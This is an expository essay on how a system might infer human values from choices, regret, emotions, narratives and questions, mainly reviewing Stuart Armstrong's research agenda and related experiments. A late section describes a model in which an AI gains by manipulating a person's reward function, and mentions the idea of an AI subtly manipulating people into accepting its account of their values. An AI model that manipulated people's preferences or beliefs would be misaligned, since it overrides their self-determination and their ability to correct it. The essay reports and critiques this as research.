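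Lewis describes an iterative method, adapted from Davidson, for dealing with this circularity. The interpreter guesses Karl's beliefs and desires, sets aside the remarks that look deceptive on those guesses, revises the guesses using the other remarks and Karl's behaviour, and repeats until nothing changes. Lewis doubted that this was adequate, partly because it relies too heavily on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does, treating speech like any other behaviour, and only then to work out what his words mean.

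## Extending trust to opinions, emotions and life stories

Regret covers only part of what people want. The woman who unwraps a sword may also say, without regretting anything, that she likes old things, hates being pitied and always tells the truth. In *Normative assumptions*, a follow-up essay on answers, emotions and narratives, Armstrong asks why an observer who trusts her regret shouldn't trust everything else she says about herself. Anyone who wants to know about her values and rationality could ask her.

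The trouble is that people lie, mislead and leave things out, and their biases make even their honest opinions unreliable. A designer might try to get round this by asking people to label examples of lies and half-truths, then training a system to discount similar statements. Armstrong puts this kind of plan into a procedure that he calls P:

1. Collect many statements that people make about their values, selected by some criteria.
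2. Collect many *meta-statements*, which are statements about how reliable other statements are, such as "I meant it when I said I was sorry".
3. Apply machine learning to both collections, with some form of regularisation.

Since no observation could confirm the result, Armstrong asks whether anyone would be comfortable with P as the definition of human values. He thinks P isn't completely useless but probably fails hideously in unusual cases. P also has no rule for choosing between conflicting accounts, so whoever runs it must decide. Wedding speeches and divorce papers, for example, would give different accounts of what people value in marriage.

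### Asking whether she meant it

The labels in P are themselves human answers, so they can be wrong in the same ways as the statements they are used to check. When the diner takes the cake and says afterwards that she wanted the salad, she may be telling the truth, or she may have wanted the cake and like to sound disciplined.

The observer asks whether she meant what she said about the salad, and she says she did. The observer then asks whether she was only saying what dieters are expected to say, and she replies that she isn't that sort of person. When the observer asks how she can be sure, she says she knows her own mind. She would give all three answers whether she was being frank or just liked to sound disciplined, so if the observer thought these equally likely before asking, they are still equally likely afterwards. An admission that she didn't mean it wouldn't be much more reliable,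 because some people enjoy seeming hard on themselves.

The observer could ask her friends to label the remark instead. One friend believes that people want what they choose, and labels it false because she ate the cake. Another has spent years on diets and labels it true, because eating the cake looks like giving in to temptation. Each label depends on the friend's view of how choices relate to wants, which is what the observer was trying to find out. Armstrong says that having one group speak and another label only uses the second group's biases to judge the first's.

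Labels can still be useful if the labellers make different mistakes from the speakers. If their errors are independent, a friend's label that agrees with the diner makes her remark more credible. If the friend is wrong exactly when she is, perhaps because they grew up with the same ideas about food, the label adds nothing. The observer can't tell which is true without already knowing what the diner wanted.

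Meta-statements may also be less reliable than the statements they are about. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong argues that most people have never worked out consistent views at this level, so chance influences their answers even more. The diner chooses lunch every day, but she may never have thought about what would count as really wanting salad. Even a perfect lie detector would not solve this problem, because a sincere person can be wrong about herself.

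The observer can end the regress by deciding to trust some class of answers, such as those people give in private about their own earlier remarks. Like trusting regret, this is a normative assumption, and it may be a reasonable one. Someone who runs P also makes such assumptions, but indirectly, by choosing which statements to include and how heavily to penalise complexity.

### Logic and what doesn't matter

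Armstrong then looks for normative assumptions in how people tell rational from irrational behaviour. One strong assumption is that rational preferences follow the rules of logic. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, a requirement called transitivity. An even more basic assumption is that, for any two options, a person prefers one of them or ranks them equally.

These rules catch fewer mistakes than one might expect. Armstrong prefers cereal to curry on most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody would call him irrational, because time and appetite are good reasons for the preference to change. If he switched whenever the waiter wore a blue tie, people would start to doubt his rationality. Armstrong concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter", because an observer can find a contradiction in someone's choices only by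 judging that the situations were the same in every way that matters.

Philosophers who study rational choice have run into the same difficulty. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular, but staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome, and if those are two different outcomes, the preferences aren't circular.

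However, Gustafsson points out that if there were no limit on how finely we could distinguish outcomes, any sequence of choices could count as rational. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović discusses the philosopher John Broome's warning that redescribing outcomes this way can make the requirements of rationality empty.

Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. The traveller can rationally care about being a coward, so the two ways of staying at home can count as different. The rule is exact, but to use it, someone must already know which differences a rational person is allowed to care about. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* argues that standard decision theory assumes a description of the choice that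 includes everything relevant to the person. With that description, we can use the theory to check whether her preferences are consistent. An observer who has only her behaviour must get the description elsewhere.

### What a keyboard is worth

Armstrong's main example of something that doesn't matter is the random number in an anchoring experiment. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six products to 55 business students at the first meeting of a market research course. The products had an average retail price of about $70, but the students weren't told any prices. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then stated the most they would pay. Each student had a chance of having to buy one of the products on the terms they had given, under a scheme designed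 to make honest answers the best strategy.

Students whose numbers were above the median offered between 57 and 107 percent more than the others, depending on the product. The gap was wider between the fifth of the class with the highest numbers and the fifth with the lowest. In the table, a correlation of 0 would mean the digits had no linear relation to the offers, and a correlation of 1 would mean the offers rose with the digits in an exact straight line.

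| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth | Average offer, highest fifth | Ratio | Correlation between digits and offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 | 0.42 |

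Each fifth had only about eleven students, so the ratios are rough. Economists have also questioned how robust the effect is, and *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) tested it again in four experiments with ordinary goods and lotteries. A smaller effect would still support Armstrong's argument, as long as people would agree to call the shift in price a mistake.

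The students' prices were otherwise sensible. More than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the other one, so a test of logical consistency would have found little wrong with any individual student. The fault appears only when someone compares students with different social security numbers and assumes that those digits have nothing to do with the value of a keyboard.

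The students may not have known enough about the products to price them. To check this, Ariely and colleagues played a 30-second high-pitched scream to 132 people through headphones, so that they knew exactly what they were pricing. The researchers asked some whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and gave a third group no figure. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound again for various lengths of time. The averages were 40 cents after the low figure, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents with no figure.

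Even if everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, it's hard to say what the keyboard is really worth to a student who offers $56. The results don't show that $16 would have been the undistorted price. Ariely and colleagues conclude that the students either had no personal values for these products or couldn't retrieve them.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the table, it is stronger for chocolate by correlation but weaker by ratio. They also ask whether anyone could measure the bias in a single person. Each student has only one social security number, and repeating the test with a new random number might not help if, as Ariely and colleagues argue, a person's first valuation shapes later ones.

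### Insults, compliments and an audience

In a thought experiment, Armstrong compares anchoring with two imaginary variants. Suppose a buyer offers $40 for a keyboard after hearing a high random number and $25 after hearing a low one.

The second version replaces the random number with a compliment or an insult from the seller. The buyer offers $40 after the compliment and $25 after the insult. Armstrong says he would be willing to bet that some people would pay more when complimented. In the third version, the buyer also knows that the whole encounter, including her decision, will be broadcast to the world, and she makes the same offers.

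The $15 gap is the same in all three cases, but Armstrong calls the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. In terms of planners and rewards, the first gap comes from the planner, because the keyboard is worth the same to her whatever number she hears. The third comes from the reward function, because she values not being seen to reward an insult. Her offers alone can't justify treating the cases differently, because the example makes them identical.

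A sceptic could reply that the three situations have different consequences. A broadcast affects the buyer's reputation, perhaps for years, so one can explain the third verdict without mentioning emotions. This seems right, and it makes the private insult the better test of Armstrong's view, because it leaves little behind except a feeling. But his verdict is also least certain there. Many people would say that a buyer who pays $15 extra because of a compliment has been fooled by a salesman, and she might later agree.

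### How stories separate values from quirks

Armstrong explains his verdicts with what he calls *narratives*, the stories that people tell about themselves and others. In these stories, people have a few complex emotions and preferences rather than many simple ones. "Shame", for instance, covers a wide range of situations, and so did "honour" when the idea was more popular. Small, isolated preferences count as quirks or compulsions, which people feel they could lose without changing who they are.

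Anchoring experiments take place in calm, formal settings, and the random number is unrelated to anything the buyer cares about deeply. Her story about herself therefore contains no motive for the $15 gap, so it must be an error. An insult brings in pride or anger, and an audience adds other people's judgement. In most people's stories about themselves, these are good reasons to pay less, so the same $15 becomes part of what she wants.

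This helps with a problem that simplicity couldn't solve. Unlike the degenerate pairs, a narrative divides behaviour between the planner and the reward function. It does so using categories that people recognise, without a separate entry for every possible mistake.

The division is crude, though. A dislike of coriander is small and isolated, but nobody would call it an error. A man who smashes a phone in a jealous rage is acting on a strong emotion with a long history in fiction, yet he may say afterwards that he wasn't himself. Armstrong's remark that people feel they could lose their quirks may be a better guide than the strength of the emotion. A compulsive hand-washer often wants to stop, whereas most people who dislike coriander are happy to go on disliking it.

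### The customer who enjoys being pumped

Philosophers and economists often use a *money pump* to show that someone's preferences are irrational. In Gustafsson's example, an academic in 1955 could be a full professor for $5,000, an associate professor for $5,500 or an assistant professor for $6,000. He prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays much more. But he also prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and the full post to the associate one, because each time the extra prestige is worth the small loss of pay. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each swap to a post he prefers. After three swaps he has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

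A reader of *Normative assumptions* objected that this would be rational if the academic enjoyed making the trades. Similarly, someone who greatly enjoyed anchoring on random numbers might gladly pay extra for it. Observers can also mistake enjoyment for irrationality. A person who rides a roller coaster ends up back where she started, has less money, and often joins the queue again. A stranger who didn't know that people enjoy roller coasters might think the fairground was running a money pump.

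This doesn't refute the philosophers' argument. Gustafsson defines an outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the person cares about, and his argument requires the victim to end up certainly worse off in a way they care about. The academic who enjoys bribing deans has enjoyed three rounds of it, so he doesn't meet that condition. Gustafsson also requires the victim to know all the offers in advance. A far-sighted academic would accept the first of the dean's swaps and refuse the second, so Gustafsson constructs other money pumps that work even on people who plan ahead.

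The objection does apply to an observer who sees only money and contracts changing hands, because that observer has to assume the academic doesn't enjoy the trades before calling him irrational. According to the reader, anchoring counts as a bias because it isn't the sort of thing people care about, and we can learn what sort of thing they do care about only through psychology. Armstrong replied that the comment was helping him clarify the issues.

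### Teaching a system the emotions first

Armstrong proposes giving a system some of this psychology before it starts learning from people's answers. The designers first choose the main emotions and narratives they think matter, and train the system to recognise them in people. The system then uses those categories to interpret a large collection of answers and meta-answers. It can also ask its own questions, often phrased in terms of the categories, and people give feedback on its conclusions. They don't have to label which answers are reliable, because the system infers that itself.

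With P, a system finds its own patterns in the answers. It might detect that the diner praises salad mostly after lunch, and treat "after lunch" as an important category. A system that had learned about temptation and shame could ask whether she felt ashamed when she took the cake, or whether she had been looking forward to it all morning. Her answer would help determine whether the cake was a lapse.

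Armstrong prefers this approach partly because he expects it to simplify people's values in ways they would be more comfortable with, since the categories give the system some idea of what people consider important or accidental. He also thinks it is less likely to collapse into pathological behaviour, and hopes it could discover preferences that people aren't aware of but would endorse if they were. He presents these reasons as suspicions and feelings, and reports no experiment comparing the two approaches.

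Shame is also easier to recognise at a buffet than in a situation nobody has encountered before. Armstrong later worked on the general problem of safely extending concepts to new situations, which he calls concept extrapolation and discusses in an interview with Filan (2022), *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

### Which story to believe

Armstrong concedes that people's narratives are as inconsistent and poorly defined as their values, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently. Suppose one group of designers includes honour in its list of important emotions and another doesn't, and a buyer privately lowers her offer by $15 after an insult. Both groups' systems can predict her offers perfectly, but the first may infer that she values her honour and is defending it, while the second may infer that she is irritable and would be better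 off with the keyboard.

The same person can also change her story. The diner might spend years describing her cakes as weakness, then read a book about self-acceptance and start calling them treats. She eats the same cakes, but her account now places them in her reward function instead of her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a person's assessment of her own rationality depends on her history and on how someone presents the issue, so we can't "simply" use it to decide which pair is right. They were writing about a person assessing herself directly, but the argument applies equally to someone who chooses a list of emotions or answers questions about them.

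Presentation is a particular problem for a system that phrases its own questions. Asking "Did you give in?" about the cake invites a different story from asking "Did you treat yourself?" In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong suggests that survey answers can change with the order of the questions because the first question brings one narrative to mind more strongly than its rivals. Like a system that learned from regret, one that learned from shame could also influence its own evidence, by asking about shame until people felt ashamed.

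Armstrong responds that somebody has to choose. He takes the question of whether people reveal their true values when drunk and answers it with another, "do you want it to?" If drunk and sober values differ, giving weight to the drunk ones is a decision, and people will probably make it while sober. The proposal at least makes some of these decisions visible. People can read a list of emotions and argue about whether honour belongs on it, which is much harder to do with patterns a system has found in millions of answers.

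### More human answers

One objection is that recognising emotions also depends on human answers, because a system learns to recognise shame from examples that people have labelled "ashamed". Armstrong agrees that everything people train an AI on is essentially human answers of some sort, but replies that some ways of using the same kind of data work better than others, and that human feedback is more useful for distinguishing between some categories than between others.

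This is a reasonable reply if people are better at recognising emotions than at judging values. There is some reason to think they are, since several people can watch the diner at a particular moment and compare their answers about whether she looks ashamed. The question of whether she really values salad concerns her whole life, and she may have a stake in the answer.

Armstrong says that the system needn't be perfect at recognising emotions, because people aren't perfect at it either but do better than chance. Several imperfect judgements can be enough. If five observers are each right 65 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 76 percent of the time. But if they all learned the same story about women and cake, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and asking all five will be little better than asking one.

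To infer what someone wants from an emotion, a helper has to know what caused it as well as identify it correctly. Suppose everyone correctly agrees that the diner was ashamed when she took the cake. If she was ashamed because she cares about her health, the helper should put out salad. If she was ashamed because other people were watching, he should put out the cake and leave her alone with it.

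## Asking questions to reach the preferences in a person's mental models

If the diner felt ashamed when she took the cake, a helper still has to find out whether she was worried about her health or about being seen. He could ask her to imagine eating the cake alone, with no chance of anyone finding out. If the idea still bothers her, she was more likely worried about her health. The question makes her imagine a situation and judge it. The helper wants to learn that judgement, and her answer is only evidence of it, so he can doubt what she says and ask another question.

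In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong argues that regret, emotions and narratives all give access to the mental models people use to judge situations. He admits that "model" may be too grand a word, because people often have only a passing fragment in mind, such as "he's being silly". Observers might one day read these fragments directly from the brain. Until then, they can look for regret or surprise, which show that events differed from what the person's model predicted, or trust what people say when they have little reason to lie. Armstrong expects more honesty from a relaxed person confiding in a computer than from a worker with an insecure job speaking on stage to the whole office.

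### Two programs for playing poker

A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows what direct access could add. Alice may be calling Bob's bet for money or for love. The five cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently.

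A program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards would put it at 99.9 percent, while one that used Bob's confidence might put it at 20 percent. Both programs would have her call Bob's bet, the first because she wants his money and the second because she wants to lose to him.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, Armstrong argues that watching Alice for longer can show whether she wants money or Bob's love only because observers already assume a great deal about how humans behave. Most people would look at how she responds when Bob flirts, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. But an agent could want Bob's love and still act exactly like a money-lover in every situation, even with its closest friends. It wouldn't seem human to anyone who knew what it wanted, but observers couldn't rule it out from its behaviour.

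Reading the program would reveal this strange agent, as long as the program's labels are accurate. *Learning human preferences* explains how that can fail. Armstrong imagines an agent whose observations feed into a "beliefs" module and a "preferences" module, both of which feed into a module that selects actions. Someone who saw the code without the names could swap "beliefs" and "preferences", and the labels would still fit the structure. They could also shrink both modules to wires and count everything else as part of the action selector. That gives the indifferent pair again, and it is simpler than the sensible labelling because it doesn't have to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

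To address this, Armstrong adds assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in them tend to come with personal crises. A module that changes with every card is therefore unlikely to hold Alice's preferences. With enough of these assumptions, only sensible labellings might remain, but Armstrong concedes that beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled to separate even with many examples. One reader wondered whether any part of the code has to correspond to preferences, since they might just be an onlooker's way of interpreting the agent. Armstrong agreed that people interpret robots and each other this way, but thought a good definition might still make preferences a natural category.

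### A short rule that finds a long reward function

One worry about normative assumptions is that listing enough of them amounts to writing out the sensible pair by hand. Armstrong gives an example where a short assumption is enough. An observer with the agent's source code looks for a function R that turns any history of events into a number, and a function p that takes R and a history and returns an action. If the observer establishes that the agent always acts by running p on R, the assumption assigns R as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it assigns a reward of zero.

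The rule takes only a few lines to write, while R and p could take millions. If Alice's program contains a table of how much she values ten thousand outcomes, the rule locates the table, so nobody has to write it again.

However, Rice's theorem implies that no general method can check these conditions for every program. Programmers can also disguise their code, so the rule will miss some reward functions. As Armstrong describes it, the rule can also get the sign wrong, because it doesn't check that p acts to make R large. Engineers often write programs that minimise a quantity, such as a delivery robot's fuel use. The rule could return fuel use as the robot's reward, and a helper who relied on it would burn as much fuel as possible.

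Armstrong points out that the rule returns zero when applied to a human brain. He wants a more complicated rule, full of assumptions about how people work, and doesn't mind if it gives nonsense for other agents. He sees no reason in advance why this rule must be as complex as the reward functions it finds. So there could be a fairly short rule for human beings, but this doesn't show that there is one.

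### Partial preferences and how to find them

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda sets out a plan for finding such a rule, and he discusses it in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). A utility function scores every possible outcome, and he wants to build one for each person out of small judgements that he calls *partial preferences*. A partial preference exists within a person's mental model and compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. For instance, someone going to the cinema might prefer to take a friend. Her mental model contains the film, herself and the friend, and almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting her judgement.

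Armstrong chooses to count these judgements as the pieces of what a person wants, and calls the choice a normative assumption. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because two people who behave identically can have different mental models.

Armstrong's first formal definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, splits a description of the world into what the person is thinking about and everything else. The diner's partial preference compares cake with salad while everything else, such as the weather and the company, stays the same. In *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited*, he found that this definition compares only two values, so it can't express a judgement as simple as "the more people smile, the better", which ranks three smiles above two and two above one. He replaced the definition with a preorder, a more general kind of ranking that can leave some pairs of worlds unranked,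 although he thought this was further from how people think.

An observer also has to know what the symbols in a person's head refer to. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes testing a symbol's meaning by what it predicts. If a pattern of brain activity predicts that a rabbit is nearby, or that the person will soon talk about rabbits, it probably means "rabbit". If someone claims that a pattern means "hunger" but it occurs only during sex, the claim is wrong. Armstrong warns that an observer could make almost anything match by coincidence by defining the patterns elaborately enough.

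At any moment, a person has only a few of these models in mind. The observer brings up others by asking *one-step hypotheticals*, which are brief questions that don't put the person in an unusual mental state. The observer can say "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but can't give a long description that might change the person's opinions.

*Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example based on the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10 percent chance that all of them die. Someone who replies that no object is worth a life has expressed a single partial preference. In his own two-paragraph answer, Armstrong considered the relic's history, the feelings of religious people and the firefighters' acceptance of risk, and counted the danger as equivalent to one certain death, before deciding against the rescue.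 He treats this answer as many partial preferences joined by reasoning, so he would use each one separately and not count the final verdict as a partial preference.

Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it relative to others. Armstrong lowers the weights of preferences about extreme situations, because people are unfamiliar with such situations. To put preferences on a common scale, he scores the best possible outcome 1 and the average outcome 0, then multiplies by the weight. He says he couldn't find a scale with all the formal properties one would want. He then adds together preferences about the world. Preferences about oneself, such as wanting to be someone who understands black holes, seem more fragile to him, so he combines them in a way that makes it hard for a gain in one to compensate for the loss of another.

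### A person who is afraid of flying

People also have *meta-preferences*, preferences about which preferences to have or how to weigh them. In Armstrong's agenda, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences. He mentions someone who fears flying but would rather not be afraid, and made-up numbers can illustrate how his method would treat this case.

Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister overseas, with a weight of 5, and dreads the flight, with a weight of 7. If flying and staying at home are the only outcomes, Armstrong's scale gives the better outcome for each preference a score of 1 and the worse one −1. Flying scores 5 − 7 = −2 and staying at home scores 2, so by this method she wants to stay at home. If she also wishes to be free of the fear, and that wish reduces the fear's weight to 3, flying scores 2 and staying at home −2. If a milder wish reduced the weight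 only to 6, staying at home would still score higher. The result depends on how much a meta-preference changes a weight, and the agenda has no formula for that.

Reducing the weight in a calculation doesn't make the woman less frightened on the plane. A helper who books her a ticket hasn't granted her wish to be free of her fear. A course of treatment might free her of it, and then her preferences would no longer conflict. If she is afraid because she greatly overestimates the risk of a crash, the agenda calls for correcting for that false belief before considering her meta-preference.

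Armstrong contrasts this fear with the fear of touching fire, which people are happy to keep. Amusement park rides fall in between, since nobody wants to be too scared to get on, but a ride that felt completely safe would be dull. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, he says that he doesn't see reflexes as embodying values, although he counts people's attitudes towards their reflexes as meta-preferences. On this view, the woman's jolt of panic at take-off does not in itself embody a value, but if she pictures the flight beforehand and judges it unbearable, that judgement is a partial preference, so an observer would need to distinguish the panic from the judgement.

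The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar structure in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, and a *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to move one to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to act on his wish to abstain. In Frankfurt's view, that makes the wish to abstain more truly his own, even when the craving is stronger and he takes the drug.

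Armstrong doesn't give meta-preferences this authority. In his agenda, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour needn't override a strong love for a particular person. If the woman wants her wish to see her sister to win out over her fear, Frankfurt would say that she identifies with that wish, but Armstrong's sum could still favour the fear. This is an advantage of Armstrong's approach, since people hold many higher-order wishes casually or because they sound respectable. But a single weight doesn't show whether the woman wants to stop being afraid or only wants to get on the plane despite her fear. Frankfurt's vocabulary distinguishes these cases, and a helper should act differently in each.

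Meta-preferences can also refer to themselves. "All simple meta-preferences should be penalised" is a simple meta-preference, so it applies to itself. Armstrong avoids most such loops by arranging meta-preferences in levels and letting each one affect only those at lower levels, but he leaves the self-referential ones as an unsolved problem.

### Detecting lies about values

If the woman tells her sister that she doesn't mind flying, an observer needs to know whether she means it. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggests training an AI to detect lies about facts, then applying it to a large collection of statements about values. People aren't very good at spotting lies, but a machine might do better. This also avoids a problem with procedure P, which relied on people's opinions about whether others meant what they said. Others can check whether a man was at the cinema on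 Tuesday, so the training labels don't depend on anyone's view of values.

The plan assumes that lying about values resembles lying about facts, which Armstrong calls a normative assumption. He defends it by guessing that people evolved to have a model of their own values and to use similar models to interpret others. Their values would then feel like facts to them, and misreporting either should produce the same hesitations and grimaces. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to argue for values they reject and checking whether a detector trained on factual lies flags their statements. But the researchers would have to take the volunteers' word for which values they reject.

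A commenter objected that most people who claim values they obviously lack are sincere. They believe that they are kind or love animals, and ignore the occasions when they behave otherwise, so a perfect lie detector would pass all their statements. For Armstrong this isn't always a failure, because he defines values by the model in the person's head, and a sincere statement describes that model. But the same person may use a flattering model when describing herself and a different one when deciding what to do, and the detector can't be used to determine which should count. Another commenter pointed out that "I value animals" conveys very little even when it is true, and that "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative.

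### When the questioner changes the answer

Asking a question can create the preference that the answer seems to report. Someone who has never thought about conscious plants will form a view when asked about them, and further questions can push that view a long way. Armstrong's agenda includes several safeguards:

- It counts only answers to one-step hypotheticals, asked at or around a single moment.
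- It restricts conditional preferences such as "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X", which would otherwise let long persuasion back in. They count only if a short stream of information could meet the condition, and they count for more if they fit a consistent story about who the person is or wants to be.
- It aims to remove any reward that the questioner could gain by steering the answers.

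These rules would stop a machine from spending a month persuading the diner to love salad. They do less to prevent a single loaded question, since "Did you give in?" is as short as a neutral question.

Removing the reward for steering is probably the most important safeguard. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that a system can flip a switch in a person's mind. With the switch off, she follows her own policy. With it on, she perfectly pursues whatever reward function the system chooses, Rᵃ. Let R be what she really wanted, and let ε be the probability that the system gives to Rᵃ being her true reward function once the switch is on. The expected value of flipping the switch is

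ε × (the best possible total under Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) × (what pursuing Rᵃ achieves under R).

With the woman persuaded to love pebbles, a tiny ε was enough for the system to gain from manipulating her. But the system can gain even if ε is zero and it knows exactly what the person wants. Suppose the woman who fears flying would achieve a total of 6 by her own efforts, out of a possible 10. The system can choose R itself as the reward function to install, flip the switch, and get her the full 10. It can do this with anyone who isn't perfectly rational. In the model, her reward function doesn't depend on the switch, so the calculation is unaffected by the fact that she has stopped running her own life. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

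Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he expects people to reject any machine's account of their values just because it came from a machine. His written agenda suggests that if designers were confident the account was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader asked why people shouldn't be free to change the account and learn from experience if they changed it badly. That seems better, because not wanting a machine to dictate one's values is also a preference, and Armstrong says nearly everyone has it.

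### Extending preferences to unfamiliar situations

Partial preferences come from ordinary life, but a utility function has to score outcomes that nobody has experienced. Armstrong considers this the hardest part of the problem. His example is people who are bred to want very strongly to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Most objections to slavery assume that the slaves are unwilling, so existing preferences conflict in this case.

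*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. For example, choosing "natural" food over artificial food doesn't reveal what a person values about it. Armstrong tries to infer this from what people associate with the word. People who say "natural" often mean healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and each of these is easier than "natural" to apply to a food that hasn't been invented yet.

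A reader of the agenda doubted that such methods could go far enough. He valued conscious experience, but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was conscious, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could tell either. He suggested studying how people do philosophy and teaching that to an AI. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet, but called it a symbol grounding problem. That doesn't make the problem any easier. Predicting when someone will say "conscious" works for people and dogs, but people disagree about whether to apply the word to a machine.

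In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice*, a critic argued that an AI that copies people's mental models will copy their mistakes, and will overextend them by considering far more options than a person would. Armstrong answered with the rule "if someone is drowning, I should help them". Once the AI knows what the words mean, it can use rescue methods the person has never heard of. It can treat the preference as strong in clear cases and weaker in doubtful ones.

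The critic also pointed out that brains contain models of other people. If a wife is thinking about what her husband wants for dinner, a scanner might mistake his preferences for hers. Armstrong's reply didn't deal with this directly. The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't do such scanning for at least ten years, and Armstrong conceded in response that he may have been "a bit glib" about neuroscience. Even so, the critic was more optimistic about this approach to learning values than about any other.

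*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the agenda has too many hand-designed parts. It compares the agenda to early image recognition, where researchers wrote detailed rules for recognising objects, an approach later outperformed by large models with lots of computing power. Its strongest doubts are about meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

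Armstrong answered the comparison with image recognition in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. Researchers could tell that large models were better by checking whether a picture really showed a cat. Nobody has a list of people's true values to check against, so researchers can't use more data to find out which method is right. This is a good reason to keep some assumptions explicit, but it also means that nobody can check whether the handmade parts work. Armstrong replies that small changes to the method should alter the result without making it disastrous, though he accepts that this needs testing. For example, if a future designed for an even mixture of two moral theories is acceptable, one designed for a 45 to 55 mixture should be too.

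In 2019, Armstrong estimated that the agenda had at least a 10 percent chance of leading to safe AI, and that there was a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches. By his 2022 interview with Filan, he was working on concept extrapolation. In one of his examples, a system sees pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The pictures don't determine whether the system should go by the faces or the writing.

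Some recent research uses the questioner's influence deliberately. Many AI systems learn from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, which requires assuming a model of how people make those choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to express their preferences in a way that better fits the assumed model. This could make the answers easier to interpret, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether the researchers changed only how people express their preferences or also what they prefer.

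## Computer experiments on learning values from actions and words

Training people to answer in line with an assumed model, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to do, makes sense only if the learning system already has such a model, which is a rule for how likely a person is to say each thing given what she wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes one rule for speech, demonstrations, physical corrections and switching a robot off. It treats each as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less well according to her reward function.

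### Speech as a choice

A sentence has no reward of its own, so Jeon and colleagues link everything a person could say or do to the robot behaviour it stands for, which they call *grounding*. "Avoid the rug", for example, stands for all the routes that keep off the rug. The probability that the person picks option c from a set of options C is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

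where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Here r is her reward function and ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for. If c stands for several behaviours, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The number β measures how reliably she picks better options. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, a β of 2.2 means that she picks it about 90 percent of the time.

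What we can learn from a person's remark depends on what else they could have said. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Switching a robot off is also informative. The person could have left it running, so whatever it was about to do was probably worse than stopping. Even a row of shoes by a front door is evidence of what people want, since somebody took the trouble to line them up.

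People rarely list the options they considered, so the system has to guess them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. If a helper hears the diner ask for salad and wrongly believes fruit was also available, the helper will conclude that she prefers salad to fruit.

### A speaker who is right nine times in ten

Suppose a helper watches the diner take the cake and considers two pairs compatible with her choice. In one she likes cake, and in the other she wants salad but gives in. He gives the first pair a 70 percent probability and the second 30 percent. She then says, "I really wanted the salad." He assumes that people are right about what they want 90 percent of the time.

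| Pair | Probability before she speaks | Chance that she would say this | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake | 70% | 10% | 0.07 | 21% |
| Wants salad, gives in to cake | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 79% |

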